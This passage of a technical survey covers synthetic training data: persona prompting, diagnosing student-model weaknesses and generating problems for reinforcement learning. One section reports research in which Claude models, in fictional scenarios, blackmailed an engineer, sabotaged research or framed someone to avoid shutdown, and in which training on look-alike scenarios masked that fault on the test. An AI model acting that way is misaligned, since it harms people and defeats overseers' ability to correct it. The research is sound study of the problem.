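Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of instructions generated with personas with two sets written by people. The table shows four of their five measures. Higher n-gram diversity means more variety, while higher scores on the other three mean less variety. Compression ratio measures how much a file shrinks when a program removes repetition. Self-repetition counts long phrases that recur in different texts, and the last measure uses embeddings to estimate how similar the texts are.

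| Instructions | n-gram diversity | Compression ratio | Self-repetition | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human) | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.44 | 2.47 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.00 | 2.84 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 constraints | 1.51 | 3.20 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both sets of instructions written with personas were less diverse than both human-written sets on all five measures, so personas evidently do not make synthetic instructions as varied as human ones. But the comparison included no synthetic instructions written without personas, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, personas narrowed the gap.

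The Tülu 3 set's low diversity may also be an effect of the skill it was meant to train. Its instructions came from 33 examples and 25 types of constraint, so phrases about paragraphs and word counts were bound to recur.

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) compared text generated with and without personas, though for harmful online comments instead of instructions. Personas increased the variety of wording with every generator. Part of the improvement with GPT-4o came about because it tended to refuse the request when it had no persona, and refusals are all much alike. For instructions, *PIKA* (2025) reports that removing personas made prompts substantially easier and less diverse.

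### Short and detailed personas

Kambhatla and colleagues also tested how personas affect responses, this time including a comparison without personas. They used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from Persona Hub. The models answered each prompt without a persona, with a detailed one, or with a short one that kept only the first clause. For example, a public relations manager with insights into strategy and press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". In some runs, the prompt also limited the response to about the length of the human answer. The table shows n-gram diversity, which was 3.03 for the human responses.

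| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| Short persona | 2.85 | 3.23 |
| Detailed persona | 2.84 | 3.26 |
| No persona, length limit | 3.08 | 3.32 |
| Short persona, length limit | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 3.08 | 3.38 |

Personas made the output of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, more diverse, but hardly changed the diversity of the smaller Llama model's output. Without a length limit, they even made Llama repeat long phrases more often. The researchers found no meaningful advantage in using detailed personas over short ones.

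The length limit raised the diversity scores more than personas did. Part of that increase may come from how the scores are calculated, since such measures tend to vary with text length. Researchers who compare data with and without personas should therefore check that the texts are about equally long.

The content of the responses changed less than their wording. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 with short and detailed personas had an average embedding similarity of 0.79. The similarity was higher for longer prompts, probably because a persona affects the answer less when the request is detailed.

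These results do not show that short personas would be enough to generate a million instructions. Most short descriptions will still differ in a set of 100, but in a set of a million, many would be identical, such as "a nurse" or "a teacher", and the generator would again receive the same prompt many times. The experiment also varied who answered a fixed request, whereas Persona Hub's main use is to vary the request.

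### Personas in pretraining text

The best evidence that personas can improve a trained model comes from the pretraining study by Chen and colleagues. They collected 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write educational texts about them. The simplest prompt contained a topic and keywords. A second version added one of four styles, such as a blog post or an academic textbook. A third added both a style and a persona as the intended reader. For each text, GPT-4o received several random personas and chose the one that best suited the topic.

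The researchers combined each synthetic dataset with the same 34 billion tokens of real text and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The second dataset contained 12.64 billion synthetic tokens and the third 12.90 billion, with the same total weight in training. Adding personas raised the diversity score $D$ and the average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading. The benefit remained after instruction tuning.

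The topics, styles, generator and amount of text were nearly the same in this comparison, but greater diversity may not be the only reason for the improvement. Choosing a suitable reader for each topic may also have made the explanations clearer. The researchers designed the diversity score themselves, and older measures gave inconsistent results on the same data. The models learned from educational texts, so the result may not apply to instructions.

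Another experiment in the study tested the effect of repeating similar prompts. Chen and colleagues generated 10, 20 or 30 texts for each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics, and gave every dataset the same weight in training. Even without personas, more topics generally led to more diverse data and better models. More texts per topic helped at first, but then the benefit levelled off or reversed.

In a fourth version, GPT-4o received several topics with the personas and could combine them freely. Its text was less diverse than when it received one topic, perhaps because it kept choosing similar combinations.

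### Demographic and evolved persona sets

The mix of people in Persona Hub depends on which kinds of people a model associates with web pages. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas (2025) instead aims to match the make-up of a real population. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fixed set of 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics.

Matching a population means that rare people stay rare. If 1% of users have some unusual need, a random sample of 100 personas has a 37% chance of including none of them. Paglieri and colleagues therefore aim to cover the whole range of possible people, even if the proportions are unrealistic. They developed programs that generate personas for a given situation, such as using a food delivery app in London. The search for a good program worked as follows:

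1. A language model writes questionnaires for different situations. Each measures two or three dimensions, such as budget and dietary preferences.
2. A program receives the situation and the dimensions, places 25 personas at different points along them, and expands each into a full description.
3. Another model plays each persona and answers the questionnaire.
4. Six measures assess how widely the answers spread.
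5. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to improve computer code, rewrites the best programs, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

The table compares the best program with three alternatives. The first column of results gives the share of possible answers covered on ten questionnaires that the search had not used. The second compares 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a standard personality test and gives the share of the human range that the personas covered.

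| Source of personas | New questionnaires | Human personality range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 82% | 62.9% |
| Program with a prompt designed for diversity | 65% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 73% | 51.5% |
| Names only | 44% | 28.1% |

The evolved program also matched the proportions of real personality scores best, although the search had rewarded range, not realism. But the comparison favours the program, because it receives the dimensions it should vary, whereas the Nemotron personas came from a random sample made for no particular questionnaire. Demographic statistics also describe attributes such as age and occupation, which determine little about personality.

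The wider range carried over to free text to some extent. When Paglieri and colleagues described a car crash with a distracted driver, some of the evolved personas became angry, while personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when the car was badly damaged. But the researchers did not train a model on the output, so the study does not show whether more varied personas lead to more useful instructions.

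### Stereotypes

A model given a persona writes the instructions it associates with that kind of person, and those associations may be stereotypes. Kambhatla and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona prompts flattened identities or turned people into caricatures. Stereotypes also undermine the diversity that personas are meant to provide. If a model associates every farmer with questions about crops, a thousand different farmer personas will produce much the same instructions.

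Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found regional stereotypes while building *PersonaFactory*, a bank of 743,010 personas. When models chose occupations to fit each region, Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, and many personas in Eastern Europe and Asia worked in agriculture. The researchers instead drew occupations from a list of 575, independently of region. This removes the occupational stereotypes, but also any real regional differences in the jobs people do. A model judge then flagged only 0.2% of the personas as noticeably stereotyped. This figure may be too low, since the judge could have the same biases as the models that generated the personas.

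Whether personas should represent a real population depends on their use. A developer who claims to simulate typical users needs realistic proportions, which matter little if the goal is only to generate varied mathematics problems. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative. Another common weakness was a vague target, with 43% of the studies aiming at an undifferentiated "general population".

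### A training test with and without personas

Doan and colleagues also ran one of the few training experiments that compare the same requests with and without personas. Most personas describe who someone is but not how they write. When the researchers rewrote existing requests using Persona Hub's format, a judge found the persona's style in only 5.5% of them, compared with 3.1% without a persona. Their own format, which describes habits such as punctuation, typing errors and abbreviations, raised the share to 69.2%. Detail can therefore have an effect if it concerns the property a developer wants to vary.

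For the training test, the researchers took 79,817 existing conversations and had models rewrite the user's messages in the style of a persona while keeping the request the same. This varies the wording but not the content, so it does not test Persona Hub's main promise of new kinds of problems. The researchers trained Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter base model, on four versions of the conversations and averaged the scores over three training runs.

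| User's messages | Replies | Median reply length (characters) | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1,131 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Original | New | 2,618 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Restyled | Original | 1,131 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Restyled | New, written for the persona | 956 | 69.7 | 67.0 |

The first and third rows have the same replies, so the 3.8-point drop in IFEval score between them comes from restyling the messages alone, possibly because the old replies no longer suited the new messages. The rewriting may also have changed some requests, since only about three-quarters of the messages in the full dataset kept exactly the same request.

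With new replies written for each persona, the IFEval score was slightly higher than with the original data. The GSM8K score was about three points lower, but most of that loss probably came from the new replies, since the score also fell when only the replies changed. The gain on IFEval is hard to attribute to the personas because the messages, the instructions to the teacher model and the length of the replies all changed together. The teacher saw a description of the persona, and its replies to the restyled messages were less than half as long as its new replies to the original messages.

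None of the four versions made the model measurably better at handling typing errors, missing punctuation or abbreviations. However, the model trained on the complete persona data adapted more to the user's style than the model trained on the original conversations. It matched the user's formality more closely and was much more likely to use emoji when the user did.

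## Diagnosing weak skills and generating examples for them

Personas and rewriting rules contain no information about the student model's mistakes, so to target its weaknesses, developers have to test it, work out what its mistakes have in common and describe that pattern in the generation prompt. Finding the pattern is the hardest step, because a wrong answer rarely reveals its cause.

### One wrong answer, several possible faults

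Take the truck problem with mixed units. The tank holds 57 litres (about 15 gallons), the trip is 322 kilometres (about 200 miles), and the truck travels 20 miles per gallon. It needs about 10 gallons, so it does not have to refuel. Suppose a student model answers that it does. At least three different mistakes lead to this answer:

| Calculation | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 322 / 20 | 16.1 gallons | The student left the distance in kilometres. |
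| 400 / 20 | 20 gallons | The student added a return trip that the problem does not mention. |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 gallons | The student multiplied instead of dividing. |

A failed item is a problem that the student got wrong. The failure may be due to chance, because a model that samples its answers can fail a problem it usually solves. A weak topic is a subject in which the student fails many items, such as fuel consumption. A weak skill is something that many answers require and the student often fails to do, such as converting units before calculating.

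The three diagnoses lead to different training data. Practice on the failed item may teach the student little beyond that one answer. Data on the weak topic would contain more fuel problems, many of which need no unit conversion. Data on the weak skill could include problems on other topics, such as recipes and medicine doses with mixed units. But any of the three faults in the table could produce the answer "yes", so a developer who sees only the answer cannot tell which skill the student needs to practise.

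### EvalTree groups whole problems

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, look for weaknesses by sorting the items of an existing benchmark into a tree. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry. They build the tree in four steps:

1. A language model reads each problem with its correct solution and describes the required skill in one phrase.
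2. Another model computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. A clustering program divides the phrases into two to ten groups, then divides each group again, down to single problems.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

The method then compares the student's accuracy in each group with a threshold that the user sets. It uses a binomial test to calculate the probability of a score that low or lower if the student's true accuracy were equal to the threshold, and it counts the group as weak if this probability is below 5%. For example, if the threshold is 50%, a score of 2 out of 10 does not mark a group as weak, because a student with 50% accuracy would solve two or fewer problems 5.5% of the time. A score of 4 out of 20 is also 20%, but it does mark the group as weak, because the same student would solve four or fewer only 0.6% of the time.

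A broad group counts as weak only if all its larger subgroups are weak too. Otherwise, a student that is good at arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra could appear weak at algebra in general. The method does not correct for the number of groups tested, so in a large tree some groups will look weak by chance.

To test whether EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues simulated students with ten known weaknesses. In one version, the student had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary problem and a 14% chance of solving one that involved a weakness. EvalTree recovered the known weaknesses better than two other methods, one that compares 50 failures with 50 successes and one that sorts problems into a flat list of skills. For example, it identified a weakness in using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, while the other two found only a general weakness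 in polynomials or equations.

The researchers also tested whether the diagnosis improved training. For each method, a model wrote the same number of new problems, using either a general description of the benchmark or weaknesses from one of the three lists. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 2.5 times as much accuracy on MATH with EvalTree's list as with the general description. EvalTree's list also worked best for a second student model on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. The results are averages over five random seeds.

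A list of weaknesses gives the generator several prompts instead of one, so the new problems may also have been more varied. Variety probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the other two lists also supplied several prompts and worked less well. A better control would have used randomly chosen groups from EvalTree's own tree, to test whether the groups had to be ones where the model was weak.

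A low score can also result from a flaw in the test. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, Zeng and colleagues found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4 was not missing a skill, and training it on data generated to fix this apparent weakness could have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

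### CRAFT groups the requirements of an answer

EvalTree puts each problem in the tree once, so it can identify the kind of problem a student fails, but not the part of the answer that went wrong. CRAFT, which Gupta and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in July 2026, starts from rubrics. A rubric is a list of separate criteria that an answer should meet. For the truck problem, the criteria might be to convert the distance into miles, divide it by the mileage and compare the result with the size of the tank. A student that fails only the first criterion probably has trouble converting units.

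The researchers used PRBench, a set of professional questions with rubrics by experts. Its finance part has 629 prompts and 10,806 criteria, and its legal part has 532 prompts and 9,637 criteria. A typical prompt therefore appears in CRAFT's tree 17 or 18 times, once for each criterion. The method has five steps:

1. **Describing skills.** A language model turns each pair of prompt and criterion into a short description of the skill it requires, without the details of the case. Criteria from different prompts can then end up in the same group.
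2. **Building the tree.** The top two levels follow PRBench's own labels. Below them, a program clusters the descriptions into small groups, and a language model repeatedly writes broader labels and assigns each group to one of them. The finished tree has six levels.
3. **Scoring.** The student answers every prompt, and a model judge marks each criterion as passed or failed.
4. **Selecting weak nodes.** A program searches the tree from the top for nodes, or groups, with low pass rates.
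5. **Generating examples.** For each selected node, a model writes 40 prompts. It receives the node's description, examples from the node and descriptions of nearby nodes that it should avoid overlapping with. A filter removes near-duplicates, and a teacher model writes the responses.

The score of a node $v$ for a student $M$ is the average

$$
s_M(v)=\frac{1}{|L(v)|}\sum_{(x,r)\in L(v)}g_M(x,r)
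$$

where $L(v)$ is the set of pairs of prompt $x$ and criterion $r$ below the node, and $g_M(x,r)$ is 1 if the student's response to $x$ meets $r$ and 0 if it does not.

The search considers only nodes with more than 30 criteria. It starts with a low maximum pass rate and raises it until it has found enough nodes. Once it selects a node, it excludes every node above and below it. Suppose a node about financial ratios has two branches of 100 criteria each. The student passes 30% of the criteria about choosing the right figures from the accounts and 66% of those about calculating with them, so the whole node scores 48%. With a maximum of 35%, the search selects only the first branch. If the student had passed 33% of the criteria in each branch, the search would have selected the whole node.

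Unlike EvalTree, CRAFT does not test whether a low score is statistically significant. With 31 independent criteria and a true pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so some of the lowest nodes will score low partly by chance. The judge's mistakes also affect the scores. CRAFT does not check whether the student fails the new prompts.

### The comparison with EvalTree and random data

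Gupta and colleagues trained four models on data from CRAFT, EvalTree and a random method, which generated new examples from randomly chosen prompts in the same domain. They aimed for 1,000 examples per method, or 25 nodes' worth for CRAFT, and used the same teacher and training settings throughout. They then tested the models on seven legal and six finance benchmarks not used in the diagnosis. PRBench requires long answers, whereas these benchmarks mostly require a choice, a label or a number, so a model could not have done well just by copying the style of good PRBench answers.

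| Student | Domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

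CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight rows. Its mean lead over random data was 3.1 points, but most of that came from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. EvalTree's mean lead was only 0.7 points, and it did worse than random data in three rows. Its original result on MATH was much stronger, perhaps because Zeng and colleagues diagnosed their student on one set of MATH problems and tested it on another.

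The averages also hide large losses. On a test of sentiment in financial texts, Qwen3-8B scored 82.1 when trained on CRAFT's data and 71.8 when trained on random data. On questions about company filings, it scored 12.7 with CRAFT's data and 21.8 with random data. The tables omit the models' scores before training, so they show which data worked best but not how much any of it helped.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the lead over random data to organising the skills into a tree and targeting the weak ones. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the random method does neither. CRAFT's generator received a description of a skill and its place among related skills, which might produce better examples even for skills the student already had. Generating data for randomly chosen nodes of the same tree would test this, as would using another student's weak nodes, which Kim and colleagues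 did with their computer-use agents.

The error bars are also too narrow for a comparison of training data. The researchers trained each model once on each dataset and sampled its answers several times, so the error bars reflect randomness in the answers but not in data generation or training. Scores could vary a lot from sampling alone. After training on EvalTree's data, Qwen3-4B's score on one legal benchmark had a standard deviation of 15.9 points.

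### Choosing how specific a weakness should be

Another experiment suggests that the unmeasured variation may be large. Gupta and colleagues tested whether weak nodes should come from different depths by comparing CRAFT with versions that took all weak nodes from the finest level of the tree or from the level above, with everything else unchanged. In the table, the random scores and the last column come from the main comparison.

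| Student and domain | Random | Finest level | Level above | Varying depth | Varying depth, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, legal | 49.9 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 46.9 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 51.0 |

Varying the depth gave the best score each time in this experiment, though its lead for Llama in finance was only 0.2 points. According to the paper, a fixed depth can split a broad weakness into fragments or merge a narrow one into something too general.

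The legal results fit the case for targeting less well. In finance, all four fixed-depth versions beat random data, but in law all four did worse than random data, by up to 6.8 points. These versions also targeted skills the student had scored badly on, and they used the same tree. If scores from the two experiments are comparable, targeted data can be worse than untargeted data when the targets are too broad or too narrow.

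The other possibility is that training on 1,000 examples gives unstable results. For Llama in law, two ways of choosing weak nodes from the same tree differed by 10.2 points, more than any difference between methods in the main comparison. For Qwen3-4B in law, the same method scored 50.4 in one experiment and 53.0 in the other, a difference of 2.6 points, which is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree on those benchmarks. Repeated training runs would show which explanation is right.

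### Practising the failed questions

A simpler approach is to train on the questions the student failed, without searching for skills first. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026), a September report on a model for industrial purchasing, compares this with random selection. The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model in a late phase of pretraining, so it does not test instruction tuning, but its control is a closer match than CRAFT's.

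A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote questions about documents from the student's training text. About 113,000 questions remained after cleaning. The student answered each one at least eight times, and Qwen3.7-Max rated the answers from 0 to 5. A question counted as a weakness if the average rating was low and the main fault was a knowledge error. About 34,000 questions (30.1%) were weaknesses.

Three copies of the student then continued training from the same point on the same number of tokens. The first received only documents, the second also received 25,000 weakness questions with answers, and the third received 25,000 random questions with answers. The test used 5,000 other questions. The first column of results gives the average log-probability of a reference answer, where closer to zero is better.

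| Training data | Log-probability | Judge's rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | −1.8189 | 2.159 |
| With random questions | −1.7417 | 2.206 |
| With weakness questions | −1.7304 | 2.217 |

Training on random questions improved the average log-probability of the reference answer by 0.0772, and targeting weaknesses added only 0.0113. If the average is per token, as its size suggests, the weakness questions made each token about 1.1% more probable, on average, than the random ones did. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the model trained on weakness questions 51.6% of the time.

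The comparison somewhat understates the effect of targeting, because about 30% of the random questions would have been weaknesses too. If the benefit is proportional to the share of weaknesses, the full effect would be 0.0113 / 0.7, or about 0.016, which is still small.

Alibaba trained each version only once and gives no confidence interval for the difference. It acknowledges in the report that the advantage over random selection is modest. Most of the gain came from training on questions and answers, regardless of which questions were used.

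### Learning from the wrong answers

Failed questions also provide wrong answers, which ordinary instruction tuning does not use. Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *APT*, train a model to prefer the correct answer over its own mistake. The method repeats three steps:

1. **Finding failures.** The student answers the questions in a training set, and a judge model scores the answers. Low-scoring answers are paired with the correct ones.
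2. **Finding similar examples.** A program tags the failed questions by type, using the tagging method from *#InsTag*, and looks for similar questions in a pool of existing instruction data. It adds about as many examples as there were failures, so that the student does not overfit to a small set.
3. **Training.** The student trains on the pairs, and the new version goes through the process again.

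For an instruction $x$ with correct answer $y$ and the student's answer $a$, the loss in its usual form is

$$
-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)+\alpha L_{\mathrm{SFT}}
$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this round of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are fixed weights. The first term falls when the correct answer gains more probability than the wrong one. It can also fall when both lose probability, if the wrong answer loses more, so the second term, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, keeps the correct answer likely.

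Rao and colleagues started with models trained on a mix of arithmetic, programming and general data. They then took failures from one dataset at a time and compared preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on failures and similar examples.

| Student | Skill | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning on failures | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 34.1 | 32.6 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Programming | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
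| Llama-2-7B | Following instructions | 19.1 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 58.2 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 43.7 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Following instructions | 30.0 | 27.2 | 35.0 |

Scores on a set of general tests did not fall, so the extra training did not weaken the students' other abilities. Targeting alone cannot explain APT's gains, because the ordinary fine-tuning was also targeted and lowered three of the six scores. Most of the benefit apparently came from contrasting right and wrong answers.

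The study partly tested whether the failures had to match the skill. The match mattered for Llama's mathematics score, which rose to 39.2 with arithmetic failures but only to about 34.8 with failures on the other two datasets. It made little difference to Llama's score for following instructions, which rose to 25.0 with matching failures and 24.2 with arithmetic failures. Mistral's score for following instructions did depend on the match (35.0 compared with 30.6).

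### Having a stronger model explain the errors

A developer can have a stronger model explain each failure, instead of grouping failures or training on them directly. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build 553,992 examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that answers questions about images.

They collected questions that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right, from the training sets of four benchmarks. One question was which colours were in a sweater. The correct answer was pink, green and white, but LLaVA gave only pink. GPT-4o suggested that LLaVA might have attended only to the main colour, missed a detailed pattern or overlooked the plural in "colors". GPT-4o then wrote new questions that would exercise the same abilities, such as one about the patterns on several outfits.

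Some new questions used the original image. For others, GPT-4o wrote a description, and another model generated an image from it. GPT-4o also rated the finished examples, and the researchers kept only those with the highest rating. Human raters gave the explanations an average of 2.81 out of 3, so they usually seemed plausible. However, one answer is not enough to confirm the cause of an error.

The table shows LLaVA's scores after adding different data to its original training mixture. For each benchmark, the second and third rows use the same number of examples, which ranges from about 5,600 to 10,100 across benchmarks. CoSyn is another synthetic dataset of images with questions.

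| Added data | InfoVQA | ScienceQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 |
| Real examples from the benchmark | 31.6 | 70.0 | 54.3 |
| Examples built from errors | 30.8 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| 125,000 from CoSyn | 29.6 | 70.9 | 57.7 |
| 125,000 built from errors | 33.2 | 73.0 | 61.1 |

For OK-VQA, GPT-4o wrote 9,009 new examples from only 607 failures, and training on them worked better than training on the same number of real examples. But the experiment did not test questions that GPT-4o wrote from randomly chosen examples. The results for CoSyn do not provide this missing comparison, because only the error-based data started from the benchmarks' own training sets. The gains could therefore come from GPT-4o's writing skill or from similarity to the test, rather than from the use of failures.

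The same data also improved models whose errors were not used to create it. Adding it to the training data for a version of LLaVA built on Gemma-2B raised the InfoVQA score from 21.8 to 29.8, a larger gain than for the original model. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues present this as an advantage of the dataset. The result also suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on diagnosing LLaVA in particular.

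Another result shows that a diagnosis can easily confuse ability with answer format. When the researchers added 10,579 training examples for failures to recognise objects, LLaVA's accuracy on a two-way test with pictures of pets rose from 39.6% to 96.4%. Random guessing would score about 50% if the classes were balanced. A model that scores below that probably has trouble with the question format as well as the pictures, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer.

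### Whether targeting teaches the test

When training data is built from a model's failures on a benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark can rise without a wider improvement. Removing copies of test items does not prevent this, because new examples can still imitate the benchmark's subjects, wording and answer format. EvalTree's original experiment used 4,000 MATH problems for diagnosis and the other 1,000 for testing, and the image study also diagnosed and tested on different parts of the same benchmarks, so both tested on new problems of the same type. CRAFT used a stricter test with separate benchmarks, and its advantage over random data was small in four of the eight combinations of student model and domain.

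*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of the problem, though the weakness was in behavior rather than in a skill. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar scenarios in which the model behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

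| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The advice data matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the tokens and had the best overall result on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on the similar scenarios, almost never used blackmail on the test. However, it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

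In such a case, training a model on data that resembles the test can be worse than useless, because it removes a warning sign without fixing the fault. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer training data that differs from the test, so that a better score is evidence of a broader change in the model.

The researchers designed both the scenarios and the advice data to correct the same fault, but defined that fault differently. The scenarios correspond to the failed items, while the advice data addresses a possible underlying weakness in reasoning about why an action is wrong. If that diagnosis is right, the result supports targeting skills instead of items. Their experiment does not show that general data is better than targeted data, because the advice data was also targeted.

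However, the responses may have mattered more than the choice of situations. When the researchers made the advice data, Claude revised both the prompts and the responses. Without the revision of the prompts, the trained model misbehaved 2% of the time, within the margin of error of the full method. Without the final revision of the responses, it misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

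Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on similar cases when a model has a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one way of bypassing its safeguards, because a test for that fault covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

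## Generating problems the model solves only some of the time

CRAFT and most other diagnostic methods test a student and then train it to imitate a teacher's responses. Reinforcement learning can instead train the student on its own attempts, if something can check them. It works best on problems that the student solves only some of the time, so developers try to generate problems in that range of difficulty, which shifts as the student improves.

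### Why mixed results teach the most

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model tries the same problem several times, a program compares each final answer with a key, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

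$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. With eight attempts, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
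|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The combined advantage of the correct attempts is largest, at 4.00, when four of the eight attempts succeed.

A very hard problem rarely produces a mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of being mixed. The chance is 57% for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 90% for one it solves 25% of the time. Weakness is therefore a matter of degree, because a problem far beyond the model's ability is as useless for this kind of training as one it has mastered.

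### Turning failed problems into solvable ones

The problems that reveal a weakness most clearly may thus be too hard to learn from. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, use them as a source of concepts for new problems. Their method, published in June 2025, has four steps:

1. **Recording failures.** The student, a Qwen2.5 base model, first trains on existing mathematics problems. A problem counts as a weakness if the student never reaches 50% accuracy on it and its accuracy falls over the course of training. The 7-billion-parameter student had 915 such problems out of 12,000.
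2. **Recombining concepts.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as distance formulas in three dimensions. A program combines concepts from the same branch of mathematics, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings, and Llama writes a problem from each combination. Branches with higher failure rates get more problems.
3. **Answering and filtering.** Language models rate the quality of the problems. A reasoning model then answers each one several times, and a problem stays only if at least half of the answers agree.
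4. **Matching the difficulty.** The student tries the remaining problems, and the method keeps those it solves 25% to 75% of the time.

The preliminary training makes the diagnosis more reliable because it removes failures that aren't lasting weaknesses. The base model failed many problems that it learned to solve soon after training began.

Each run began with a million generated problems and ended with 40,000. According to the paper, nearly 35% of all generated problems fell in the 25–75% range. But in the 32-billion-parameter run, the quality filter alone removed 78% of the problems, so the 35% is probably a share of those that reached the last step.

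The difficulty filter also removes wrong answers, because a student rarely repeats a teacher's particular mistake. Liang and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with known answers, using a teacher that was weaker overall than the student. The teacher's most common answer was right on 85.4% of the problems. When they kept only problems where more than half of the teacher's answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.4%. It reached 97.5% on the 407 problems where the student also gave the teacher's answer at least a quarter of the time.

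The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. The control models continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. The published averages use a single attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and in AIME 2025. The last column shows the gain recalculated with the paper's averages over 32 attempts for those two tests.

| Student | Original problems | With SwS problems | Gain | Gain with 32 attempts on AIME |
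|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

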